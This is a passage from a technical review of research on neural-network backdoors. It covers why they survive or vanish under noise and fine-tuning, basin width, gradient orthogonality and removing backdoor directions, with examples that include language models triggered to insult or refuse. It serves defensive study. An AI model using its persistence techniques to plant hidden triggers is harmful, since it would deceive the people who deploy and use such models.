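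A collapse alone would not explain the bias toward the attacker's label. If the noise had made each copy give an arbitrary label, that label would be the attacker's only about one time in ten, and the average ASR would be near 10%. Something in the backdoored weights must therefore favour the target class. The cause may simply be the training labels. Relabelling a random 10% of the images as the target class raises its share of the labels from 10% to 19%, which could leave the network with a general preference for that class.

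The backdoor survived less well on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The ASR with noise was 51% and 42% for two ResNets and 79% and 62% for two VGGs, while clean accuracy was between 11% and 22%. Zhao and colleagues also tested networks whose weights had been altered so that they gave four particular images randomly chosen wrong labels. For the VGGs on CIFAR-10, noise cut the success rate of that attack from nearly 100% to 36% and 19%. This contrast with the backdoor fits a collapse in which the network gives everything one label, because such a network couldn't produce several different wrong labels. The contrast could also arise because errors tied to four images are more fragile than a backdoor learned from thousands.

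### Switching on the backdoor without its trigger

The trigger detector could also explain why a damaged network is biased towards the target label. In the four-neuron network, the detector is ReLU(z), which is 0 on clean inputs. Perturbing it to ReLU(z + 0.7) adds 3 · 0.7 = 2.1 to the score of every input, so even a clean input with x = −1 scores 0.1 and gets the target label. The same change has no effect in a clean network whose third neuron has an outgoing weight of 0.

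*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in transformers that classify text, where the triggers were features such as writing style or sentence structure instead of fixed words. Zeng and colleagues took 80 ordinary texts from classes other than the target and measured the model's confidence in the target label as they moved the weights along two random directions. In the region they plotted, the backdoored model had three peaks of high confidence and the clean model had none.

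They then searched for perturbations that made the model give the target label to a small set of texts. They changed three weight matrices in one attention layer, which combines information from different words, and limited the change relative to the size of the original weights. Perturbations found in backdoored models also tended to push unseen texts towards the target label, while those found in clean models generalised less well.

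Zeng and colleagues perturbed the weights of ten backdoored and ten clean models, then measured the Hessian of the loss on ordinary inputs with the attacker's label, which is neither the clean loss nor the triggered loss. The Hessian's eigenvalues (the curvatures along its principal directions) were much smaller for the backdoored models, so these models had reached flatter places where they gave the target label without a trigger. The triggered loss could still have a sharp basin around the original weights, because the experiment measured a different loss at a different location.

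Their theorem supports the idea in a much simpler model. Inputs are sequences of random vectors from two classes, and the trigger shifts the first vector by an amount that is small compared with the difference between the classes. The network applies the same hidden weights, w, at every position. The theorem assumes that both the clean and the backdoored versions work well, with outputs within η of +1 or −1, and that some further conditions hold. Then, with high probability, every perturbation of the clean weights of length at most ε‖w‖ leaves the output on inputs from the negative class at or below −½ + 1.5η. For the backdoored weights, some perturbation within the same relative limit raises that output to at least 1 − 1.01η. With η = 0.1, these bounds are −0.35 and 0.90, on opposite sides of the decision threshold.

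Intuitively, a small trigger can flip the output only if the weights respond strongly to it, so a small change in those weights can produce the same response without the trigger. But the theorem proves only that a suitable perturbation exists, and random noise may rarely produce it. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that this happened in the networks of Zhao and colleagues, which were also image classifiers with a fixed patch as the trigger. It does show how their high ASR could be a trace of the backdoor without being evidence that the networks still recognised the trigger.

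### Fine-tuning moves in a particular direction

Fine-tuning on clean data is a more realistic test, since many users adapt a downloaded model to their own data. Pham and colleagues, in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, planted BadNets backdoors in ResNet-18 networks with 10% poisoning, using CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. They fine-tuned the networks on a small clean set and measured clean and triggered loss along the straight line from the backdoored weights to the fine-tuned ones. Clean loss and accuracy hardly changed. Triggered loss rose gradually, and the attack success rate fell to nearly zero at the fine-tuned end.

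Clean loss stays flat on the line between the two networks, so they share a basin of clean loss and only triggered loss separates them. Pham and colleagues nevertheless describe the fine-tuned network as being in an alternative local minimum. The flat clean loss matches the clean-error results of Min and colleagues for repaired models, and is a slightly stronger result because clean loss is a finer measure than clean error.

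There is a simple reason why clean fine-tuning might be especially bad for a backdoor. Training on poisoned data minimises a blend of the two losses. At an exact minimum of that blend, ignoring any penalty on large weights, the two gradients must cancel:

(1 − p) · g_clean + p · g_triggered = 0

With p = 0.1, the triggered gradient is nine times as large as the clean gradient and points the opposite way. A first small step that lowers clean loss therefore raises triggered loss nine times as fast. If the network fits both kinds of example perfectly, both gradients are zero and this effect disappears. The relation is also only approximate in practice, because real networks don't quite reach the minimum and the fine-tuning data differ from the training data. But to the extent that the clean gradient isn't zero, clean fine-tuning, unlike random noise, starts in a direction that harms the backdoor.

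In the two-weight example, fine-tuning on clean inputs can defeat the backdoor without changing the trigger's weight, b. Clean inputs don't contain the trigger, so b stays at 5. The real feature's weight, a, keeps growing because a larger a always lowers the clean log loss. Once a exceeds 5, the real feature outweighs the trigger and the attack fails.

Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on how far the weights move. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, cite studies in which ordinary fine-tuning with limited clean data did little to remove image backdoors. If a network already classifies the clean images confidently, its gradient on them is small, so fine-tuning may barely move the weights and the backdoor can survive even in a narrow basin.

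### Narrow basins in language models

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, used the width of the basin to explain why language models forget backdoors. They studied three fairly small models (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2-1B), with about 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights. The triggers were a fixed phrase, a word suggesting that the model had been deployed, and a topic of discussion. When triggered, the backdoored models responded with either an insult or a refusal to help.

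The researchers fine-tuned the backdoored models on data without triggers, for classifying sentiment, solving math problems or following instructions. They also mapped the loss on triggered inputs around these models by moving the weights along two orthogonal directions. They found that ordinary poisoning often leaves a model in a narrow, sharp basin of this loss. Even modest drift during fine-tuning can move the weights out of the basin, and the attack success rate (ASR) then falls rapidly.

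*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports how much of a backdoor remains after fine-tuning on programming and school mathematics. For two attacks based on ordinary poisoning, persistence fell below 30% in every model, and often to 0% in the larger ones. BadEdit, which writes a backdoor directly into the weights, kept almost 100%, although its attack success rate (ASR) was substantially lower than that of the strongest attack. Persistence evidently measures the share of the original effect that remains, so it can be high even when that effect was weak.

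Fine-tuning could have moved the weights a long way, so forgetting alone doesn't prove that the basin is narrow. The map in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* is more direct evidence, but it covers only two directions among about a billion. A useful control would move the weights as far as fine-tuning did, but in random directions. If the loss on triggered inputs stayed low, the direction of fine-tuning would explain the forgetting better than a basin that is narrow in every direction.

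When fine-tuning weakens a backdoor, accuracy on the ordinary task needs checking too. In one case, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* fine-tuned the whole model without any of the sentiment data it had originally learned from. The ASR ended at 67%, but accuracy on the sentiment task also fell, to 81%. Some of the damage to the backdoor may therefore be ordinary forgetting of a task the model was no longer trained on.

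### Why a backdoor can be both narrow and robust to noise

The two findings are compatible because they concern different directions. Zhao, Xie and colleagues argue that backdoor behaviour typically depends on a few highly sensitive directions. If so, the situation resembles the million-weight example, in which a move of 0.1 in the worst direction does as much damage as a random move of 100. Fine-tuning would only have to move partly along the sensitive directions to erase the backdoor, while most of a random perturbation would fall in directions that hardly affect it.

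Chen et al. (2026), in *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found the same contrast for ordinary abilities. Larger language models tolerate random changes to their weights better, but for every ability tested, the loss rises steeply in the worst direction. Fine-tuning designed to do harm moves the weights almost along that direction. These results are consistent with larger models often losing ordinary backdoors completely during fine-tuning, even though they tolerate noise better. Backdoors may not be unusual in having a basin that is wide in most directions and narrow in a few.

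The noise in the CIFAR-10 experiment also probably moved the weights much further than fine-tuning usually does, about as far as the distance between two separately trained networks. Sharpness near the original weights predicts only the effect of small changes, not which label a badly damaged network will give much further away.

Part of the apparent disagreement may come from comparing a loss with a success rate. If the probability of the attacker's label falls from 99% to 51%, the triggered log loss rises from 0.01 to 0.67, but that label is still the most likely one and the attack still works. The basin of triggered loss can therefore look narrow while the ASR remains at 100%. In a language model, the attack may require a whole sequence of words, so small drops in the probability of each word can greatly lower the ASR.

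The different results for VGG and ResNet on SVHN suggest that architecture also matters. The ResNets on CIFAR-10 may not be robust at all, because their noisy copies may have collapsed. To compare image and language backdoors properly, we'd need to measure both kinds of loss over the same range of relative distances, for random noise and for fine-tuning.

### Training can change the width

The width of the basin also depends on how the attacker trained the network. Pham and colleagues compared ordinary backdoored networks with ones trained to reach a region where the triggered loss is flatter. The straight path mentioned earlier runs from one of these flatter networks to its fine-tuned copy. The backdoor kept working along that path, and clean performance improved slightly.

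This doesn't prove that the basin was wider. Pham and colleagues also found that the clean gradients of these networks stayed small during fine-tuning, so the weights may have moved less. The straight-line plots don't show how far the weights moved, so they can't rule this out. Plotting triggered loss against the distance moved would separate the two explanations.

The language-model results also show that backdoors are not inherently fragile. *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* reports consistently high attack success rates after fine-tuning when training had explicitly broadened the basin, across three models, three triggers, two kinds of response and three fine-tuning tasks. This supports the idea that width affects persistence, though the training could also have made the backdoor stronger before fine-tuning began. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, an attack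 designed for persistence kept 99–100% of its effect on every model, while ordinary poisoning kept less than 30%.

A narrow basin of triggered loss therefore isn't a consistent sign of a backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure triggered loss, and must look for an effect on clean inputs, as Zeng and colleagues did. Sharpness on clean inputs could differ for other reasons, such as poor training data, so *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) compares clean models with both backdoored networks and networks trained on wrong labels. One of its backdoors comes from an attack that takes sharpness into account. This is a harder test than ordinary poisoning because the attacker has influenced the property that the defender measures.

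## Are backdoor and clean features orthogonal and linear?

Whether clean fine-tuning erases a backdoor depends on both the width of the basin and the direction in which the weights move. A backdoor should survive if clean training moves the weights at right angles to everything the backdoor relies on. Zhang and colleagues argue that this roughly holds for most attacks, and that backdoors behave linearly. Their study of 14 attacks and 12 defences is the main source for both claims. It finds some separation between the backdoor and the clean task, but much less than orthogonality would imply, and the linearity it measures isn't a property of weight space.

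### Learning the backdoor first

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets poisoning. After 10 epochs the ASR was 100%, while clean accuracy was 71% and rose to 94% by epoch 100. They describe this as two stages, in which the network learns the backdoor first and then the clean task. This lets them use the theory of continual learning, which studies networks that learn tasks one after another and tend to forget the earlier ones.

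The stages overlap a good deal, since the network learned most of the clean task in the first one. The backdoor may also last only because the poisoned images stay in the training data throughout. To separate the stages properly, Zhang and colleagues trained another network for 10 epochs on poisoned data and then for 100 epochs on clean data alone. It finished with a clean accuracy of 91% and an ASR of 100%.

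A backdoor can survive long training on clean data, but the BadNets backdoors did not survive when Pham and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean data. A useful theory of persistence would predict whether a given backdoor will survive.

### What the theorems assume

The theory treats the network's output as linear in its weights, which is a good approximation for very wide networks whose weights move little during training. Let w₁ be the weights at the end of the first stage and w₂ the weights at the end of the second. For any input x, the output f is then

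f(x, w₂) = f(x, w₁) + ∇f(x, w₁) · (w₂ − w₁)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Zhang and colleagues define orthogonality as the last term being zero for every triggered training input:

∇f(x, w₁) · (w₂ − w₁) = 0

Under Theorem 3.4, the output on triggered inputs is the same after the second stage as before it. The proof takes one line, because the assumption removes the only term that could change the output. The theorem therefore assumes the relevant orthogonality and doesn't show that SGD produces it. Nothing in the proof is specific to backdoors, so anything else the network had learned in the first stage would persist under the same condition.

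Some later theoretical work makes similar assumptions. *Angel or Demon* (2026), which studies backdoors in reinforcement learning, makes the "simplifying assumption" that the curvature of the loss does not couple the backdoor direction to the rest of the gradient.

Theorem 3.6 does without exact orthogonality. Let r₁ and r₂ be the mean squared errors on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's label, after the first and second stages. Let Δ be the change in the output on a triggered input during the second stage. Then

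r₂ ≤ 2 · r₁ + 2 · (mean of Δ²)

This is the general inequality (u + v)² ≤ 2u² + 2v², applied to the old error and the change. If r₁ is 0.01 and the mean of Δ² is 0.02, for example, r₂ is at most 0.06. The theorem is useful only if we know that Δ is small, and Lemma 3.7 gives a bound for that:

mean of Δ² ≤ (1/n) · ‖(CᵀC)⁻¹‖² · ‖e‖² · ‖CᵀB‖²

The columns of C are the output gradients for the clean images, and those of B are the gradients for n triggered images. The list e contains the network's errors on clean images after the first stage. The last factor adds up the squared dot products between each clean gradient and each triggered one, so it is zero if every such pair is orthogonal.

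The proof of the lemma also assumes that C is invertible. This defeats the lemma's purpose, because the clean gradients then span all of weight space and only a zero triggered gradient can be orthogonal to all of them. Using the smallest weight change that fits the clean data gives the same bound without this assumption, when the clean gradients are independent and there are fewer of them than weights.

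A more serious problem is that the bound is very loose. Suppose that 45,000 clean gradients and all the triggered gradients have length 1, and that every clean gradient has a dot product of 0.19 with every triggered one, which matches one of the angles Zhang and colleagues measured. The last factor divided by n is then 45,000 · 0.19², or about 1,600, and ‖(CᵀC)⁻¹‖² is at least 1. The lemma would allow the mean of Δ² to be about 1,600 times the total squared error left on the clean images. Individual gradients may be closer to orthogonal than the averages in the experiments, but they would have to be far closer for the bound to be useful.

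### How Zhang and colleagues measured both properties

To measure orthogonality, Zhang and colleagues computed the loss gradient with respect to all the weights, averaged over separate batches of 1,024 clean and 1,024 triggered images. They then calculated the angle between the clean and triggered averages.

Their definition instead compares the output gradient for each triggered input with the whole displacement from w₁ to w₂. They could have tested this definition directly on the network they trained first on poisoned and then on clean data, because it has both sets of weights.

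To measure linearity, they first ranked neurons by how involved they were in processing triggered images and kept the top 3%. The ranking used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among its contributors. They then added random noise to the inputs of this sub-network and fitted a linear relationship between the changes in each layer's inputs and outputs. The score is R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the fit explains, so a perfectly linear relationship scores 1.

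The table shows some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Lira generates an invisible pattern for each image, SIG overlays a fence-like pattern, and Reflection blends in another image to look like a reflection. The composite attack's trigger is a combination of ordinary image features. The last column gives the ASR after neural attention distillation (NAD), a repair method that fine-tunes the network to match the internal attention patterns of a clean one.

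| Network | Angle, epoch 10 | Angle, epoch 100 | Cosine, epoch 100 | Linearity, epoch 100 | ASR after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.37° | 78.79° | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.87% |
| Lira | 62.37° | 72.78° | 0.30 | 1.00 | 100.00% |
| SIG | 59.18° | 72.16° | 0.31 | 0.77 | 96.47% |
| WaNet | 62.30° | 65.44° | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.31% |
| Reflection | 54.52° | 61.03° | 0.48 | 0.88 | 99.01% |
| Composite | 39.98° | 42.95° | 0.73 | 0.68 | 93.89% |
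| Clean network | 31.07° | 42.27° | 0.74 | 0.47 | – |

### How close to a right angle is 79 degrees?

The BadNets angles correspond to cosines of 0.30 after the first stage and 0.19 after the second. A ResNet-18 has about ten million weights, and two random vectors in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√10,000,000, or 0.0003, which puts their angle within a few hundredths of a degree of 90. The measured cosines are 600 to 1,000 times larger, so by this standard the gradients overlap a great deal.

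The cosine also measures how much a small clean training step affects the backdoor. At a cosine of 0.19, a step down the clean gradient reduces triggered loss 19% as much as a step of the same length in the best direction. A step in a random direction typically changes triggered loss 0.03% as much, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it.

However, ten million dimensions may be the wrong comparison, because gradients don't spread evenly over weight space. If they varied within only k dimensions, chance would give cosines of about 1/√k. A cosine of 0.19 would be typical if k were between 25 and 30, and a cosine of 0.30 if k were about 11. A classifier with ten outputs could conceivably have gradients this concentrated, so the size of the cosine alone can't rule out chance.

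The sign is more informative. By chance, about half of the angles would be above 90 degrees, but all 13 attacks in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison have angles below 90 degrees at both stages. The networks share an architecture and a dataset, so they aren't independent samples, but the pattern strongly suggests that the clean and triggered gradients have a common component.

At an exact minimum of the poisoned training loss, the two gradients would cancel, so the angle between them would be 180 degrees. The angles here were not 180 degrees, so these networks had not reached an exact minimum.

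Zhang and colleagues treat about 70 degrees as orthogonal, following earlier work on deep networks. By this standard, BadNets, Lira and SIG are orthogonal after the second stage. But some of the angle comes from network size. For BadNets on plain convolutional networks, the final angle was 60 degrees with four convolutional layers, 69 with six and 76 with eight. Zhang and colleagues note that the gradients of different tasks generally become more orthogonal in wider networks, whether or not one of the tasks is a backdoor.

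Sampling noise also pushes angles towards 90 degrees, because it adds a different random component to each batch average. The clean network's 42 degrees may show how large this effect is. The description of the method doesn't specify which two batches this figure compares, but if both contained clean images, two samples of the same task are 42 degrees apart. Assuming the triggered batch is equally noisy, we can correct the BadNets cosine of 0.19 by dividing it by 0.74, the cosine of 42 degrees. This gives about 0.26, or 75 degrees. The composite attack's 43 degrees would then be about the same as the angle between two samples of the clean task.

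Differences between runs may be large too. With a WaNet trigger, 10% poisoning and full training confidence, the angle was 59.79 degrees in one experiment and 73.76 in another that appears to use the same settings. This 14-degree gap is larger than many of the gaps between attacks, so small differences in the table shouldn't carry much weight.

### Backdoors that are less orthogonal

If orthogonality were what made backdoors last, attacks with small angles should be fragile. A calculation in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) shows why they needn't be. After a small clean training step of size η,

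change in triggered loss ≈ −η · (g_clean · g_triggered)

An angle above 90 degrees makes the dot product negative, so the step raises triggered loss. At 90 degrees the step has no effect to first order, and below 90 degrees it lowers triggered loss, which strengthens the backdoor. Alignment is therefore the best case for an attacker, and orthogonality is neutral.

Recent work on persistent attacks relies on conditions that are weaker than orthogonality or different from it. *BadCLIP++* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, the clean and backdoor gradients are at most 90 degrees apart. *BadGCL* (2026) studies networks that learn a series of tasks on graphs. In its setting, if the gap between triggered loss and clean loss stays small, training that preserves the clean task also preserves the backdoor. The gradient of this gap is the difference between the two loss gradients, so it is zero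 when they are identical, not when they are orthogonal.

Zhang and colleagues themselves found effective backdoors at small angles:

- The composite attack, at 43 degrees, had an ASR of 94%.
- Label-specific attacks flip images from one chosen class only, so the network must recognise both the trigger and the original class. Their angles were between 47 and 53 degrees, with ASRs of 89% to 96%.
- In another variant, the training data included random noisy patterns with correct labels, which forced the network to learn the exact trigger. Its angles were about 72 degrees for a patch, 62 to 68 for a blended image and 60 to 63 for WaNet, with ASRs above 99%.
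- Replacing ReLU with Softplus, a smooth version of it, gave a BadNets angle of only 47 degrees, and the ASR was still 100%.

A backdoor can work without orthogonality. Zhang and colleagues argue that orthogonality makes backdoors easier to remove, because a repair can then change the backdoor's part of the network without disturbing the rest. The composite and Reflection attacks both have small angles and survived NAD, which fits this explanation. It also fits the first-order calculation, in which clean fine-tuning strengthens a backdoor whose gradient is aligned with the clean gradient.

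However, the angle poorly predicts whether an individual attack survives NAD. Lira and SIG, at 73 and 72 degrees, survived almost intact, while WaNet, at 65 degrees, did not. Linearity doesn't explain these exceptions either, since Lira has a perfect linearity score.

### Four separate claims

Discussions of orthogonality and linearity often combine four claims that require different measurements.

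| Claim | What it concerns | What it would tell us |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal gradients | The slopes of two losses or outputs at one setting of the weights | A small step for one task has no first-order effect on the other |
| Orthogonal weight displacements | Two completed changes to the weights | The changes lie along different directions, though their effects may still interact |
| Orthogonal activation directions | Patterns of neuron activity within one layer | The layer can represent the trigger separately from clean features |
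| Linearity | How outputs vary with inputs while the weights stay fixed | The trigger's effect grows in proportion to its strength |

The two-weight example shows how the first two can differ. The score is a · x + b · z, so its gradient with respect to (a, b) is (x, z). For a clean input with x = −1, the gradient is (−1, 0). The backdoor displacement, which takes b from 0 to 5, is (0, 5). Their dot product is zero, so the displacement is orthogonal to the clean gradient.

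Adding the trigger to the same input changes the gradient to (−1, 1). Its dot product with the clean gradient is 1, and the gradients have lengths √2 and 1, so the cosine is 1/√2 and the angle between them is 45 degrees. The weight changes are orthogonal but the gradients aren't, because a triggered input still contains the original object.

These are gradients of the score, as in the theorems, but the experiments use gradients of the loss. The correct label for the clean input is −1, so its loss falls when the score falls. The attacker wants +1 for the triggered input, so its loss falls when the score rises. Using the loss therefore reverses one of the two gradients, and the angle between them becomes 135 degrees. Clean training harms this backdoor, as the earlier fine-tuning example showed, even though the backdoor displacement is orthogonal to the clean gradient.

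The same distinction applies to activations. In the original four-neuron network, a clean input with x = −1 produces the activations (0, 1, 0, 0), and adding the trigger changes them to (0, 1, 1, 0). The difference, (0, 0, 1, 0), is orthogonal to the clean activations, but the clean and triggered activations are 45 degrees apart.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the fact that the gradient of a class's score with respect to that class's last-layer weights equals the activations entering the layer. In a ResNet-18 these activations are never negative, so those of a triggered photograph and its clean version can be orthogonal only if no neuron is active in both.

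Zhu and colleagues recommend repairing a model by moving its weights along the backdoor displacement while staying orthogonal to the clean task. Their theory uses weight displacements to approximate gradient directions, and the example shows how much the two can differ. They acknowledge that the clean and backdoor tasks are not always strictly orthogonal. Even if the displacements were exactly orthogonal, that would not establish weight disentanglement, which depends on how the displacements affect the outputs.

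### Linear in the inputs

The high linearity scores mean that, in the sub-network that responds to the trigger, small changes in a layer's inputs produce nearly proportional changes in its outputs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the activations. ReLU bends at zero and is a straight line above it. A neuron with an input of 5 stays on the straight part when noise moves the input to 4 or 6, while one with an input near zero may cross the bend. They found linearity scores of 0.98 to 0.99 with two other activation functions that also become nearly straight for large inputs.

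Choosing the 3% of neurons that contribute most to the activations could by itself produce some of this linearity, since it favours neurons far from the bend. The clean network's score of 0.47 suggests that the selection doesn't fully explain it, but the clean network's selected neurons may have had smaller activations. Comparing neurons with equally large activations in both networks would separate the two effects.

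Zhang and colleagues also propose that a hyperplane (a flat boundary) can capture the backdoor's behaviour and persists through clean training. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), which proves exact results for simpler models, summarises their claim as saying that a near-perfectly poisoned network implements its backdoor through an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). The argument for persistence relies on the measured linearity and on the claim that training the backdoor's sub-network doesn't conflict with training the rest, so the doubts about orthogonality apply to it too.

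We can't infer how a backdoor behaves along straight lines in weight space from its linearity in the inputs. In the four-neuron network, the trigger adds 3z to the score for any trigger strength z above zero, so its effect is linear in z. But the attack fails midway along the straight line between this network and a copy with neurons 3 and 4 swapped. A linearity score of 0.99 is therefore compatible with a barrier in triggered loss, and is not evidence that adding a fixed set of weights installs the backdoor.

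A backdoor can also be linear without being orthogonal to the clean features. A label-specific patch attack had a linearity of 0.98 at an angle of 47 degrees, and the Softplus network had a linearity of 0.99 at the same angle.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Experiments on activation directions give clearer support for some kind of separation. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) ran images through image-classifying transformers with and without the trigger, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. This method requires full knowledge of the trigger, so it is useful for studying backdoors but not as a practical defence.

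Adding the resulting direction to the activations of clean images at a single layer caused 93.7% of the images to get the target label. Subtracting it from the activations of triggered images restored the correct label for only 53.8%. The direction is an average over many images, so it may miss differences in how the trigger affects each one.

They then removed the direction from the weights. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, and W is a weight matrix that writes to the network's shared internal state, the new matrix is

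W_new = W − r · rᵀ · W

The matrix's output then has no component along r. Across 33 networks, this lowered the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The share of triggered images classified correctly rose from 2.1% to 64.7%. Only the Blended attack on CIFAR-100 kept an ASR above 5%.

The clean task evidently makes little use of this direction, so the trigger and the clean features have nearly separate effects in these networks. This is stronger evidence for separation than the gradient angles, because Karayalçin and colleagues intervened on the direction and measured both behaviours afterwards. However, the direction doesn't give a fixed offset in weight space, because the amount subtracted, r · rᵀ · W, depends on the current weights. Two networks with the same activation direction can therefore need different weight changes.

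### What survives when the trigger stops working

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that repair often disables the original trigger but leaves the backdoor's activation direction usable. They looked for other small changes to an image, which they call alternative triggers, that would move its activations the same way. For a ResNet-18 or VGG-19, they proceeded as follows:

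1. They recorded the 512 activations just before the final layer for correctly classified images, with and without the trigger.
2. They subtracted the mean clean activations from the mean triggered ones and scaled the result to length 1. This is the estimated backdoor direction, d.
3. For each image, they searched for small pixel changes that made the target label more likely and also moved the activations along d.

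They checked the direction by adding increasing amounts of it to the clean activations of 100 CIFAR-10 images. The mean probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% when the activations were moved 60% as far as the trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% when they were moved the full distance.

The table shows how often the original and alternative triggers produced the target label in repaired ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons in the most harmful way. Input-Aware generates a separate trigger for each image.

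| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

The original triggers' success rates mostly fall to about the 10% expected by chance, while the alternative triggers still work on most images. Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor remains. But clean networks are also vulnerable to small, carefully chosen pixel changes, so the alternative triggers may exploit this weakness rather than the backdoor.

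Their own comparison makes that explanation plausible. On the unrepaired ResNet-18s, a standard targeted attack that ignored d succeeded about as often as the guided search with the same limit on pixel changes. The standard and guided success rates were 99.89% and 99.78% for BadNets, and 93.63% and 92.36% for Input-Aware. Abad and colleagues say they added the guidance because a high success rate alone doesn't show that an attack uses the backdoor.

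The guidance doesn't fully solve the problem. They define the backdoor region in the final activations as everything the last layer assigns to the target label, which includes genuine images of the target class. The direction d also raises the target's score much more than any other class's, so a perturbation may align with d simply because it makes the image look more like the target class to the network.

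Karayalçin and colleagues found signs of this in vision transformers. When ordinary adversarial changes happened to produce the target label, activations in the middle layers followed the trigger direction for WaNet and BPP, two attacks with barely visible triggers. For BadNets, similarity to the trigger direction rose only in the final layers, and they attribute most of that rise to the target prediction itself. Abad and colleagues estimated their direction just before the final layer, where the backdoor is hardest to distinguish from the target class.

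The relearning test of Min and colleagues is better evidence that repairs leave part of a backdoor behind, because it included a network that had never had one. Abad and colleagues found that the original triggers worked no better than chance on clean networks, but they report no search for alternative triggers on those networks. The high success rates in the table would show that the repairs had left the backdoor's direction in place only if the same search fooled clean networks much less often.

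## What solvable models prove

All the evidence so far comes from trained networks, whose weights nobody can predict in advance. In some simple models, we can calculate the weights that training reaches with and without poisoned data, and therefore exactly how a backdoor displaces them.

### Where poisoning moves a linear model

Suppose a model computes the score w · x and learns by least squares, with labels of +1 and −1. Let w_c be the weights that minimise the squared error on clean data, and let H be the average of x · xᵀ over clean inputs, which records how strongly they vary in each direction. Moving the weights from w_c to w raises the clean error by

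(w − w_c)ᵀ · H · (w − w_c)

Now let a fraction p of the training data be triggered inputs. For simplicity they are all the same input q, with the attacker's label y. Training minimises (1 − p) · clean error + p · (y − w · q)², and setting the gradient to zero gives

w − w_c = k · e · H⁻¹q / (1 + k · h)

Here k is p/(1 − p), e is y − w_c · q (how far the clean model's score is from the attacker's label), and h is qᵀH⁻¹q, which is large when q stands out from the clean data. Training closes a share F = kh/(1 + kh) of the gap e, and the clean error rises by e²F²/h. When h is very large, the model therefore learns the backdoor almost completely, and the clean error barely rises.

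In the two-weight example, the score is a · x + b · z. Clean labels equal x, so the clean solution is a = 1 and b = 0. A triggered input has x = −1, z = 1 and the attacker's label +1. The table shows the solutions for p = 0.1 when z also varies on clean inputs.

| Mean square of z on clean inputs | Correlation of z with x | a | b | Triggered score | Rise in clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
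| 0 | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.82 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | −0.64 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | −0.38 | 0.09 |

In the first row, clean data have no component along the trigger direction, so the backdoor changes only b and leaves the clean error the same. This is the kind of offset that the second picture describes. In the other rows, changing b raises the error on clean data, so the model fits the triggered inputs partly by reducing a, its weight on the real feature. Reducing a helps because those inputs still contain the real feature but have the wrong label. In the last two rows, the attack fails even though a falls.

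Flynn and Granziol (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, solved a similar regression on random data, treating the poison as a simple change to the data matrix. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, proved upper and lower bounds on how well a model with a fixed trigger performs on clean and triggered data. They found that for normally distributed clean data, the most effective trigger lies along the direction in which the data vary least. The formula for h suggests that this is because H⁻¹ is largest in that direction.

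### One poisoned example

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* considers a single poisoned example among n clean ones. The attacker doesn't know the individual clean examples, only general facts such as their number, their maximum length R and the training settings. For classification, the learner minimises

½‖f‖² + C · (sum of hinge losses)

where f is the list of weights and C sets the importance of the data relative to the penalty on large weights. The hinge loss of an example is zero once its score is on the correct side by at least 1.

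If clean data don't use the poisoned example's direction, u, the clean and poisoned solutions satisfy

f_poisoned = f_clean + b · u, and so f_poisoned · x = f_clean · x for every clean input x

The clean task is unaffected. The proof splits the training problem into two independent parts, one for the clean data and one for the poisoned example. The second part involves only the displacement b and the length r of the poisoned example. Once r exceeds 1/√C, the solution is b = 1/r, so a longer poisoned example needs a smaller displacement. With C = 1 and r = 2, the displacement is 0.5.

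Real data may not have an unused direction, so the general theorem uses a random one, which in high dimensions is nearly orthogonal to most data. If its cosine with every clean example is below τ in size, the attack provably works when

r > ½ · (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

With τ = 0, this is the earlier condition, r > 1/√C. With 1,000 clean examples of length at most 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.1, the required length rises from 1 to about 100. This length assumes the worst case, in which every clean example counteracts the poisoned one as much as possible. In the experiments, much shorter poisoned examples were enough, and on CIFAR-10 the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean one.

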